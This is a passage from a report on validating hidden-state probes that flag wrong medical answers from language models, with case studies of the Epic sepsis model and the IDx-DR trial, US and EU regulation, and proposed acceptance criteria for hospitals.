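For specialties, the loss is measured from a separate baseline of 0.78. Clinical shorthand was the hardest style for every model, with a mean AUROC of 0.63. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the signal is fairly robust to style and specialty but can fail when the exam changes.

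Two details in the appendices of Mishra and colleagues' paper make that ordering less certain. The first is that they chose the layer using the test questions, separately for each style. A hospital would have to fix the layer before it knew how people would write. When Mishra and colleagues chose the layer using textbook prose alone, the average loss from a change of style rose from 0.095 to 0.160. The figures for the two other exams already used a layer fixed in this way, so when the layer is chosen the same way for both comparisons, rewording a question caused a larger loss than moving to MMLU-medical.

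In the rewritten material, Claude tended to make correct answers slightly longer than wrong ones, and a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77. The same classifier scored 0.52 on MedMCQA's original answers, so length stops being a useful cue when the exam changes. A probe trained and tested on MedQA's original answers, where length is also uninformative, reached 0.653. Compared with that score, the probes scored no lower on MMLU-medical and about 0.09 lower on MedMCQA, though the comparison is rough because they were trained on different text.

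In a further experiment, rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA without changing the answers did not improve AUROC (0.559, against 0.561 before). When Claude rewrote the answers too, AUROC rose to 0.727. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the way MedMCQA's wrong options are written causes most of the loss, but did not test this directly. It seems at least as likely that the probes had partly learned how Claude writes right and wrong answers.

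The scores themselves moved much more than the ranking, which is why one model's best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the styles. A fixed cut-off can fail in both directions. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply the following results at a cut-off of 0.5:

| Model and style | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, textbook prose | 79% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, clinical shorthand | 25% | 17% |
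| Gemma 3 4B, textbook prose | 73% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 4B, clinical shorthand | 96% | 89% |

The two models have nearly the same AUROC on clinical shorthand, 0.62 and 0.61. With Qwen, the system would release three-quarters of the wrong answers, and with Gemma it would flag almost everything. Staff would soon notice Gemma's failure, but Qwen's would look like a quiet day. (The layer could differ between styles, which may explain some of the shift.)

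Calibration followed the same pattern, with an average gap of 0.23 for textbook prose and 0.36 to 0.40 for the other styles. Platt scaling reduced the gap to 0.09 for textbook prose and 0.14 to 0.17 for the others. Each gap was measured on 100 answers split into ten bins, where even a perfectly calibrated score would show a gap of roughly 0.09 by chance. The scaled textbook result is therefore about as good as a test this small can show, while the other styles are probably still miscalibrated.

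### The same exam, sampled differently

A signal can lose much of its predictive value even when the topic, style and exam stay the same. Liu trained a probe to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B's answers to MedQA's training questions were correct, using the hidden state at the end of each worked answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.721 in cross-validation and 0.716 on a held-out 30% of the data, but only 0.610 (confidence interval 0.577 to 0.642) on MedQA's official test set of 1,273 questions.

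Liu attributes the drop mainly to two differences between the training and test answers. The model generated the training answers at a temperature of 0.8 (temperature controls how randomly it picks words) and the test answers at 0.1. Half of the training answers were wrong, compared with about a third of the test answers. The difference in error rates alone should not matter much, because AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so temperature is the more likely cause. Liu found that the directions separating right from wrong answers at the two temperatures had a cosine similarity of only 0.41, where 1 would mean the same direction.

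A third difference may have contributed. Liu's training set had equal numbers of three kinds of failure and left out failures that didn't clearly fit any of them, while the test set contained every wrong answer the model gave. The unclear cases were 13% of this model's failures, and they may well be harder to detect.

In the two-curve model, catching 90% of errors means flagging 68% of correct answers at an AUROC of 0.716 and 81% at 0.610. The probe still helped a little on the test set, where withholding the 40% of answers with the lowest scores raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, to 72.3%. But asking the model how confident it was gave an AUROC of 0.635, higher than the probe's 0.610. A developer who tested the probe only on the held-out split would have reported 0.716 in good faith.

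### Transfer across subjects, tasks and languages

There is also evidence that signals transfer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes for six models on trivia questions and tested them, unchanged, on other kinds of questions. For comparison, they trained a classifier whose only input was a numerical summary of the question's text produced by a separate system. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

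| Questions | Probe | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic medal winners | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| School mathematics word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The probe remained useful on several kinds of factual question and on simple sums, but was nearly useless on word problems. On new trivia questions, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so a developer who tested only on new questions from the same source would usually have chosen the text classifier, even though it transferred worse.

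Orgad and colleagues found a similar boundary with ten datasets. Their probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, and otherwise did no better than signals from the model's output. This rule is useful, but similar skills are easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. *Grounding Probes* trained its probes on a collection that included question answering and summarisation, then tested them on a second collection, HaluEval. AUROC remained high for question answering, at 0.84 to 0.94, but fell by 0.10 to 0.17 for summarisation, although the probes had trained on that task.

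Other transfer results from trivia are mostly modest. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, another set of factual questions, using a training scheme designed to improve transfer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured how hidden states respond to small changes in the input and tested its detector on DROP, a reading-comprehension set. The detector reached 0.85 for a Mistral model but averaged about 0.72 across models. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained on two question sets, tested on a third, and found that neither its method nor an ordinary linear probe transferred robustly. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) warns against assuming that one detector will work in every field.

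Results across languages vary even more. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested six models on 772 questions about popular misconceptions, in both English and Arabic. Its detector combines changes in hidden states between layers with attention patterns and token probabilities. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on English had an AUROC of 0.78 on Arabic, as good as one trained on Arabic. For the Arabic-focused model SILMA, AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.43, so a hospital using that detector to choose answers for review would do worse than if it picked them at random.

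Even the good result relied on some data from the target language. Alansari and colleagues first rescaled each language's features to the same distribution, which requires a batch of answers in the new language but not labels.

Some of the reported gains are also less certain than they look. On a second Arabic question set, Phi-4-mini's detector seemed to do better when trained on the translated misconceptions (AUROC 0.72) than when trained on the set itself (0.57). The reported scores imply that only 9 of that model's 206 test answers were correct. Each AUROC therefore has a margin of error of at least 0.17, and the gain could easily be due to chance. A test needs enough correct answers as well as enough wrong ones, although wrong answers are usually scarcer.

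A hospital has to label some local answers to find out how well a signal will transfer. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that comparing the hospital's own questions with the training questions is not enough. They also tested their probes on questions that patients had posted online. These questions differed more from MedQA than MedMCQA did on every surface measure they used, yet the two larger models' probes did better on them than on MedMCQA.

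### Exam questions and clinical questions

Those patient questions are the closest any of these studies comes to clinical use. Mishra and colleagues took posts from a public forum where verified clinicians reply. Claude extracted one correct statement from each reply and made a wrong version by changing a detail, such as the drug or the organ. On the 84 questions that passed their checks, AUROC was 0.70 for Qwen and 0.68 for Llama, but 0.61 and 0.54 for the two smaller Gemma models.

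This is encouraging for the larger models, but the selection made the task easier than real use. Among other filters, it kept only threads with a short reply and dropped those in which the clinician had answered with a clarifying question. Exam questions leave out the same cases, because the exam author supplies every fact needed to reach the one right answer. A patient may not mention being pregnant or taking a blood thinner. A model that answers confidently anyway makes a mistake that no exam contains, so the probe has had no examples of it to learn from.

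The wrong answers differ too, because Mishra and colleagues used their probes to classify ready-made statements rather than the model's own mistakes. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested this difference with two open models in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*. They partly confirmed earlier results on ready-made statements, but found that generalising to text the models had generated remained difficult.

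Ordinary clinical phrasing, such as negation, can also mislead a probe. Mishra and colleagues saw several confident mistakes in which the probe rejected a correct answer containing "not". In one, it gave a score of 0.000 to a correct exam answer stating that a drug was not likely to be the cause of a patient's symptoms. Much medical advice rules things out, so a validation set for clinical use needs many correct negative statements.

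Exam questions are still the right place to start because they are cheap and come with answer keys. A signal that fails on them is also unlikely to succeed in clinical use. A good exam result justifies the cost of labelling clinical answers, but it cannot replace testing the signal on those answers.

### What local recalibration can repair

A signal may rank answers as well at a new hospital as it did at the old one, even if its scores have shifted. The new hospital can then keep the probe and adjust only the threshold or the conversion of scores to probabilities. Suppose the AUROC is 0.75 at both hospitals, but every score at the new one is two standard deviations higher. The old threshold, which caught 90% of errors, now catches 24%. Raising it by two standard deviations fully restores the original performance.

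The repair works only if everyone's scores have shifted by the same amount. If half of the new hospital's users write in a style that shifts the scores and half do not, the AUROC is 0.75 within each group but 0.68 for all users together. No single threshold can fix this, so the hospital has to recognise the style and use a separate threshold for each, or train the probe on all the styles together. When Mishra and colleagues trained on a mix of the four styles, AUROC on the other three rose by 0.06 on average. A simpler probe may also help. One that uses the line between the average hidden states of correct and wrong answers did 0.07 better than logistic regression on clinical shorthand.

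Recalibration can't restore a signal's lost ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.56, as on MedMCQA, even the best threshold for catching 90% of wrong answers also flags about 86% of correct ones.

It is also unclear how well recalibration worked in Mishra and colleagues' data. The more flexible correction left a gap of 0.09 on textbook prose but 0.22 to 0.32 on the other styles. A correction fitted separately to each style should have done better, so this one appears to have been fitted to textbook prose and then reused. If so, the results show what happens when a hospital calibrates on one group of users and serves another, and local recalibration has not yet been fairly tested.

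The cost depends on what the hospital wants to repair:

- **The workload.** Resetting the threshold by workload needs no labels, but it fixes only the number of reviews, not the share of errors caught.
- **The detection rate.** Placing the threshold so that it catches 90% of errors takes local wrong answers. Because 20 leave too much to chance, 100 is a more sensible number.
- **The probabilities.** Take Platt scaling for a signal with an AUROC of 0.75, with 10% of answers wrong. From 200 labelled answers, the hospital could estimate the overall odds of an error to within a factor of about 1.6, but the slope only to within about 0.5 of its true value, which should be near 1. It would do better to adjust only the overall level until it has more labels.

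Any of these repairs gives the hospital a new signal that nobody has validated. If the hospital uses 100 wrong answers to set the threshold and another 138 to measure the detection rate to within five percentage points, it must label about 2,400 answers when 10% are wrong, or about 12,000 when 2% are wrong.

Most of that effort goes into the measurement, which the hospital would need even if it changed nothing. Retraining the probe adds little, because a few hundred labelled answers can be enough to fit one. A hospital that runs its own model and has done a proper local test should consider retraining on local answers instead of only moving the threshold. A hospital that receives only a score from a vendor can't retrain. A hospital also can't reuse a probe on a different model. *CHORD* (2026) found that detectors trained on one model did little better than chance on another of similar size,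 so a hospital that replaces its model has to test again.

### The Epic sepsis model

Clinical prediction has already faced these validation problems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that Epic's own tests at three sites gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

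In 2021 a team led by Andrew Wong published an evaluation of the model at an outside hospital. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives the AUROC as 0.63. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Later evaluations showed that this result was not unusual. The meta-analysis covered more than 900,000 people and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65, and almost all of the variation between results came from real differences between sites rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published results from 0.47 to 0.83, so the developer's figures were possible but far from typical.

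The original model used the same weights everywhere. Its successor, dated to November 2022 in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trains on each hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the successor at four US health systems on about 227,000 hospital visits, using scores the model produced in live use. The table also shows the score at which an alert would catch 60% of cases.

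| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site, where the old one's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. This time the results were also at least close to the developer's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The study does not show how much of the improvement came from local training, because every site trained the model locally and Epic also changed the method and the inputs.

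Local training did not produce a common alert threshold. A score of 37 would suit Emory but would miss many more cases in Michigan. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the developer considers those early scores unreliable. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so the headline figure of 60% of cases caught falls to about 42% when they are included.

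Testing a model already in use can bias the results. Its alerts may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study used those orders to define sepsis, so some predictions could be counted as correct partly because of the alerts. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the effect was small because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change and the hospitals had already been receiving alerts from the old model.

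Sepsis models are an imperfect comparison for language models. A sepsis model uses a fixed list of measurements, while people can ask a language model anything, so a correctness signal has more ways to fail in a new setting. However, a hospital can have the same language model answer a stored set of questions again, which it can't do with past patients.

Van Calster, Steyerberg, Wynants and van Smeden titled a 2023 paper *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. The sepsis results support a practical reading of that title, in which validation is still worthwhile but each test validates only one version of a model, at one place, over one period. Each of the four AUROCs in the table is precise to within about 0.01, because each site had tens of thousands of visits, but four sites are too few to predict the AUROC at a fifth with much precision. If AUROCs are roughly normally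 distributed across health systems, the 95% prediction interval for the next one starts at about 0.71 and has no useful upper limit. Adding more patients at the same four sites would hardly narrow that interval.

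## Acceptance standards before use in medicine

A hospital can use a local test to measure how many errors a signal catches and how many correct answers it flags, but someone still has to decide what numbers are good enough, preferably before seeing the results. Most of the published standards that seem to answer this question contain no pass mark.

### Guidelines, bias tools, rules and goals

A reporting guideline lists what researchers should disclose. Under STARD 2015, the guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, they should define the cut-off, say whether they fixed it in advance, explain the sample size, describe how they handled unclear results and give confidence intervals. A team that tested a signal on 12 wrong answers and chose the cut-off afterwards could comply by reporting both facts. STARD-AI, the version for AI studies, dates from September 2025 (EQUATOR Network, *The STARD-AI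 reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*) and adds items about the datasets, the AI system and possible bias against groups of patients.

Under the TRIPOD guidelines for prediction models, researchers should justify the size of their evaluation and describe its data. TRIPOD-LLM, from 2025, adapts the guidelines to language models, with items that vary by task. Neither TRIPOD-LLM nor STARD-AI specifies how many errors a system must catch.

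*Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* describes PROBAST and its update, PROBAST+AI, as a way to assess the risk of bias in a prediction study's participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. Too few outcome events, or test data that influenced the model, would count against a study. A low risk of bias makes a result more believable, but it does not mean the signal performs well, because a study with a low risk of bias could show that a signal misses half of all errors.

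Advice on precision has the same limit. Whittle and colleagues suggest a 95% interval no wider than 0.1 for measures such as the detection rate, and say that any use of a threshold needs a clear justification. An interval of 0.45 to 0.55 would meet that width, even though the estimated detection rate would be only about half.

Regulators' requirements are binding, but they often specify the kind of evidence and not the result. The US rule for software that diagnoses eye disease from photographs, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, is a good example. Developers must report four measures, with confidence intervals:

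- sensitivity
- specificity
- the share of positive results that are right
- the share of negative results that are right

They must also test the software under its expected conditions of use and may not treat several samples from one patient as independent without good reason. The rule sets no minimum for any of the four measures.

Of these standards, only a performance goal sets a threshold for passing. It is a number that a specific product must beat in a specific study, and the developer writes it down beforehand, often after discussion with the regulator. None of these standards was written for scores computed from hidden states, so the most useful guide is a medical AI product that has already met its performance goal.

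### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. IDx, which makes the system, funded the trial, and the FDA had input into its goals and statistics.

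The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The software and its threshold were fixed before the trial began. An outside company locked the system and held the results, and IDx had no access to either until the data were final.

Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes with a different camera. Three readers at a specialist centre graded these images by majority vote, without knowing the software's results.

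The plan set separate floors and higher targets for sensitivity and specificity. To pass, the trial had to show statistically that IDx-DR exceeded both floors.

| Measure | Floor | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| People with usable images | | | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

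The researchers planned to include 149 people with more than mild retinopathy and 682 without. The final analysis included 198 with it and 621 without, and the software detected 173 of the 198 cases. To find enough cases, the researchers had recruited extra people with high blood sugar partway through, and 101 of the 198 cases came from this group. They corrected specificity for this but had not planned a correction for sensitivity. The extra cases may have been more severe than usual, and severe disease was easier to detect, so sensitivity could be a little lower in an ordinary clinic. However, the researchers found no significant effect of blood sugar on sensitivity.

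An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues expected a drop, partly because the clinic staff were less experienced photographers and the reference images showed more of the retina. A correctness signal tested on exam questions could lose at least as much sensitivity when used on questions typed by busy clinicians.

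### Why the lower limit matters more than the result

IDx-DR's measured sensitivity exceeded the goal of 85%, as the paper reports, but the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. If the true sensitivity were exactly 85%, the software would still detect 173 or more of 198 cases in about one trial in five. The trial gives strong evidence that the sensitivity is above 75% but only weak evidence that it is above 85%. The software would have had to detect about 179 of the 198 cases to rule out a sensitivity of 85%.

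If acceptance depends only on the measured rate, a poor signal can pass because the test is small. Suppose a signal actually catches 80% of errors and must measure at least 85% to pass. It would pass about 41% of the time in a test with 20 wrong answers, but about 3% of the time in a test with 198.

A rule based on the lower limit shifts the risk of a small sample from patients to the developer. With 20 wrong answers, a signal has to catch at least 19 to rule out a true rate of 75%. Even a signal that catches 90% of errors would do this only 39% of the time, so its developer has a good reason to collect more errors.

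### People without a result

The software gave no diagnosis for 33 of the 852 people whom the reading centre could grade, because their images were not good enough. Ten of the 33 had the disease, a slightly higher share than among everyone else.

Sensitivity depends on what happens to those ten people. If the clinic sends them to a specialist, 183 of 208 cases reach one, or 88.0%. If the clinic treats "no result" as "no disease", the figure is 173 of 208, or 83.2%. FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, deals with this in the instructions for use, which tell staff to retest such patients immediately or refer them. (The summary counts 38 people with unusable images instead of 33, and 35 instead of 40 without a reading-centre grade.)

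Abràmoff and colleagues also calculated a worst case by assuming that the software was wrong about all 40 people whom the centre could not grade. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, still above the floor. A team testing a correctness signal can calculate the same worst case for answers its graders cannot agree on.

### From eye disease to wrong answers

Most elements of the trial have a direct equivalent for a correctness signal.

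| IDx-DR trial | Correctness signal |
|---|---|
| Locked software and threshold, out of the maker's reach | Locked signal, with test answers that the developer cannot see |
| People with and without the disease | Wrong and correct answers |
| Sensitivity and specificity, each with a floor | Detection rate with a floor, and false-alarm rate with a ceiling |
| Images too poor to analyse | Answers without a score, for example because the model's reply was cut off |
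| Readers who did not know the software's result | Clinicians who grade answers without seeing the scores |
| Clinic staff with four hours' training | Ordinary users asking their own questions |
| Repeat photographs of the same people | Repeat runs of the same questions |

For the last row, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras. The software gave the same result every time for 23 people and nine times out of ten for the other. A language model may word its answer differently on each run, so this test is at least as important for a correctness signal.

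The goals need to limit both missed errors and false alarms, because a system that flags every answer detects 100% of errors. Suppose a hospital expects a signal to catch 90% of errors and sets a floor of 80%. With 120 wrong answers, the signal has to catch at least 105 to rule out a true rate of 80% or lower, and a signal that does catch 90% of errors will pass about 85% of the time. If the hospital raises the floor to 85%, closer to the expected rate, it needs about 410 wrong answers for the same chance of passing. When 2% of answers are wrong, that means labelling about 20,000 answers instead of 6,000.

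Current signals perform far worse than IDx-DR. In the two-curve model, a signal would need an AUROC of about 0.96 to match both IDx-DR's sensitivity and its specificity. Even the trial's minimum thresholds for sensitivity and specificity correspond to an AUROC of about 0.84, which only the strongest medical probes have reached, and only on exam-style questions.

A correctness signal that matched IDx-DR's performance would not necessarily be good enough. FDA accepted that the software would miss some cases partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch what an earlier one missed. A wrong drug dose, however, may harm a patient before anyone can correct the error.

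### The rules in late 2026

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the exemption. The guidance is final and dates from 29 January 2026. It replaced a version issued on 6 January, which, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes, had itself replaced one from 2022. FDA's interpretation is not binding, but the conditions are in the statute. Software is exempt only if it meets all four:

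1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not mainly rely on the software.

FDA has so far only sought comment on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. On 18 August, FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper that covers risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. Hall Render (2026) stresses in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The comment period closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that FDA received hundreds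 of comments.

FDA's discussion paper still indicates what the agency may ask for. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes a two-part evaluation in which developers would first test a device's competence on benchmarks and then confirm it clinically. This fits the evidence on correctness signals, where exam results have poorly predicted performance elsewhere.

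The paper also discusses a file that would describe an underlying model to the FDA. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to show that their devices are safe and effective. A probe's developer could not rely on the language model's file to show this for the probe.

There is also no close precedent, since MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Developers now have less published advice on evidence. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that on 7 January FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, although the guidance of 29 January still refers readers to an international document with the same title. Developers should also check the status of FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled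 device software.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an outside body must usually assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it can be sold. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI in such products as high-risk. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, representative test data and human oversight, but sets no minimum detection rate. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, so the date may have changed.

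### Whether the signal itself falls under device rules

These rules do not clearly cover correctness signals, and how they apply probably depends on what the software does with the score. The following interpretation is an inference from the four US conditions, not an FDA ruling.

A hospital system has a reasonable case for exemption if it answers clinicians' written questions, shows its sources, and displays every answer, with a warning on doubtful ones. The "signals" in the first condition are things like heart tracings, not hidden states. The warning adds information, and the clinician can still check everything.

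The case is weaker if the system withholds doubtful answers. Clinicians cannot review an answer they never see, and they may reasonably take the release of an answer as a sign that it is safe. The fourth condition is meant to prevent such reliance. A score computed from thousands of weights also gives clinicians no medical reason to accept or reject an answer. Frier Levitt says clinicians should receive, among other things, a description of how the algorithm was developed and validated. For a correctness signal, that description should include the detection rate and the number of wrong answers used to estimate it.

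Filtering could also conflict with FDA guidance on exempt software. The older guidance required this software to offer several options. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA now intends to tolerate a single recommendation, but only where just one option is "clinically appropriate", a term FDA does not define. If a model suggests three treatments and the signal hides the two with the lowest scores, the clinician sees only one, even though several may be appropriate.

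A system that answers patients directly fails the third condition, so the exemption does not cover it. The exemption also does not cover a system that interprets scans. If such a system counts as a medical device, the FDA would probably evaluate the signal as part of it, since the signal affects which answers reach the patient.

The August discussion paper would also treat these designs differently. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), one of its two risk scales measures how independently a function acts, from giving information to acting unsupervised. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. The same probe would score low on the first scale if it only adds a warning, and higher if it decides alone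 what to release.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers also question FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. A hospital should not take an exemption as evidence that a signal works, because the four conditions for exemption do not test accuracy.

### How strict the bar should be

Some people want every product to meet a fixed, high standard before anyone uses it. Setting the standard in advance stops developers from adjusting it to fit their results and lets buyers compare products. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) are similarly strict, but they ask for specific evidence rather than a single number. Before a hospital uses a clinical model, they want proof that the information it relies on exists when help is most needed, and that it still works when conditions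 change.

The early Epic sepsis model relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when researchers counted only predictions made before there were signs that doctors were planning treatment. A correctness signal could have a similar weakness if its test questions already contain the clinician's correct diagnosis, because the model is then more likely to be right on the questions where the clinician needs the least help.

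However, a signal that misses many errors may still be better than none. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the signal with an AUROC of 0.75 caught only 24 of the 100 errors at a 5% false-alarm rate and led to 45 needless reviews. It would fail any minimum like IDx-DR's, yet reviewing 69 answers at random would catch only about 7 errors. Strict minimums can also be set without regard to how badly people do the same job. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of retinopathy cases by the same standard.

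Most groups that commented on FDA's paper do not take a side. The Chamber, which represents businesses, warns that a framework badly judged "in either direction" could delay useful tools. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for oversight proportionate to risk. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want makers held responsible for safety and performance, because makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. That argument is strong for probes, since a hospital that uses a model through an API cannot examine its hidden states. But the maker needs the hospital's help to measure how the signal performs on the hospital's own questions.

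The disagreement depends partly on what the hospital would do without the signal. If it would release all 1,000 answers anyway, catching 24 of the 100 errors is an improvement. If it would not otherwise use the model, using it with the signal means releasing 76 wrong answers. Those errors may still be acceptable if the service does enough good, as it did for IDx-DR. Fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams, so for many patients the alternative to IDx-DR was no exam.

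The signal's benefit also depends on how carefully clinicians read unflagged answers. Suppose 100 answers are wrong and clinicians spot half of them without the signal, so 50 reach patients. With the signal, they catch the 24 errors it flags, leaving 76 in the unflagged answers. If they read those as carefully as before, 38 errors reach patients. But if the absence of a flag reassures them and they spot fewer than about 34% of the remaining errors, more than 50 reach patients, which is worse than having no signal.

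One way to set the floor is to require the signal to detect at least the share of errors that clinicians would spot unaided, which is 50% in the example. If clinicians catch every flagged error, such a signal cannot increase the number of errors that reach patients, even if nobody reads the unflagged answers. The floor has to be higher if clinicians sometimes overlook flagged errors.

The acceptance standard should be set in advance for each use, because a single number for every use would be too strict for an extra warning or too lenient for a system that replaces a check. The standard should be high wherever the signal replaces human reading. IDx-DR worked without a clinician reading the images, which is a good reason for its higher standard. A weaker signal can still be worthwhile if the hospital can show that clinicians keep reading the answers it doesn't flag.

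### Pass criteria

The table lists the standards a signal should meet before a hospital relies on it. The rules and precedents in the last column apply to eye-screening software, so extending them to correctness signals is an inference.

| Criterion | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The developer locks the signal and writes down its goals before the test | Hindsight and chance would otherwise improve the result | IDx-DR precedent |
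| The lower 95% limit of the detection rate is above the floor | A small test could otherwise pass a poor signal by luck | IDx-DR precedent; the method of setting the floor is an inference |
| The upper 95% limit of the share of answers flagged is within what staff can review | A signal can catch every error by flagging everything | Inference |
| Answers without a score go to a person, and the team reports how many there are | They may contain more errors than the rest | FDA's instructions for IDx-DR |
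| The test uses real users' questions, and its intervals allow for several answers per patient | Results on exams may not carry over, and related answers add less evidence | US rule for retinal software |
| Graders do not see the scores | A low score could persuade them that an answer is wrong | IDx-DR precedent |
| The signal beats the best output-based signal at the same number of reviews, and has a higher net benefit than reviewing everything or nothing | A simpler policy might do as well | Inference |
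| A written plan says which changes require a new test | The evidence covers one version only | US rule for retinal software |

Many current probes will not meet the limit on reviews. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a hospital's clinicians can review 300. In the two-curve model, the signal needs an AUROC of about 0.92 to catch 90% of the errors within that limit, or about 0.86 to catch 80%. With a weaker signal, the hospital could hire more reviewers or use the signal only as an extra warning while clinicians continue to read every answer.

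## Staged release and monitoring in use

An acceptance test shows how a locked signal scores answers that a team has already collected and graded. It can't show what clinicians will do when a flag appears or when none does, or how the signal will perform on next year's questions or the next version of the model. Teams usually address these gaps by releasing the system in stages and checking fewer answers at each successive stage.

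Results on stored cases can differ considerably from results in live use, as a pilot in Utah shows. Before launch, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, compared its system with clinicians on 500 urgent care cases, and the two matched 99.2% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians checked every case during the first five months of live renewals and agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The difference between renewing a prescription and treating an urgent case may explain much of the gap, but renewal was the task the AI would perform for patients.

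### How clinicians respond to flags

The main danger is that clinicians trust wrong answers that nobody has flagged. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included judging AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately added errors to the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the group whose advice had no added errors, and the adjusted gap was 14 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because only three of the six cases had the added errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

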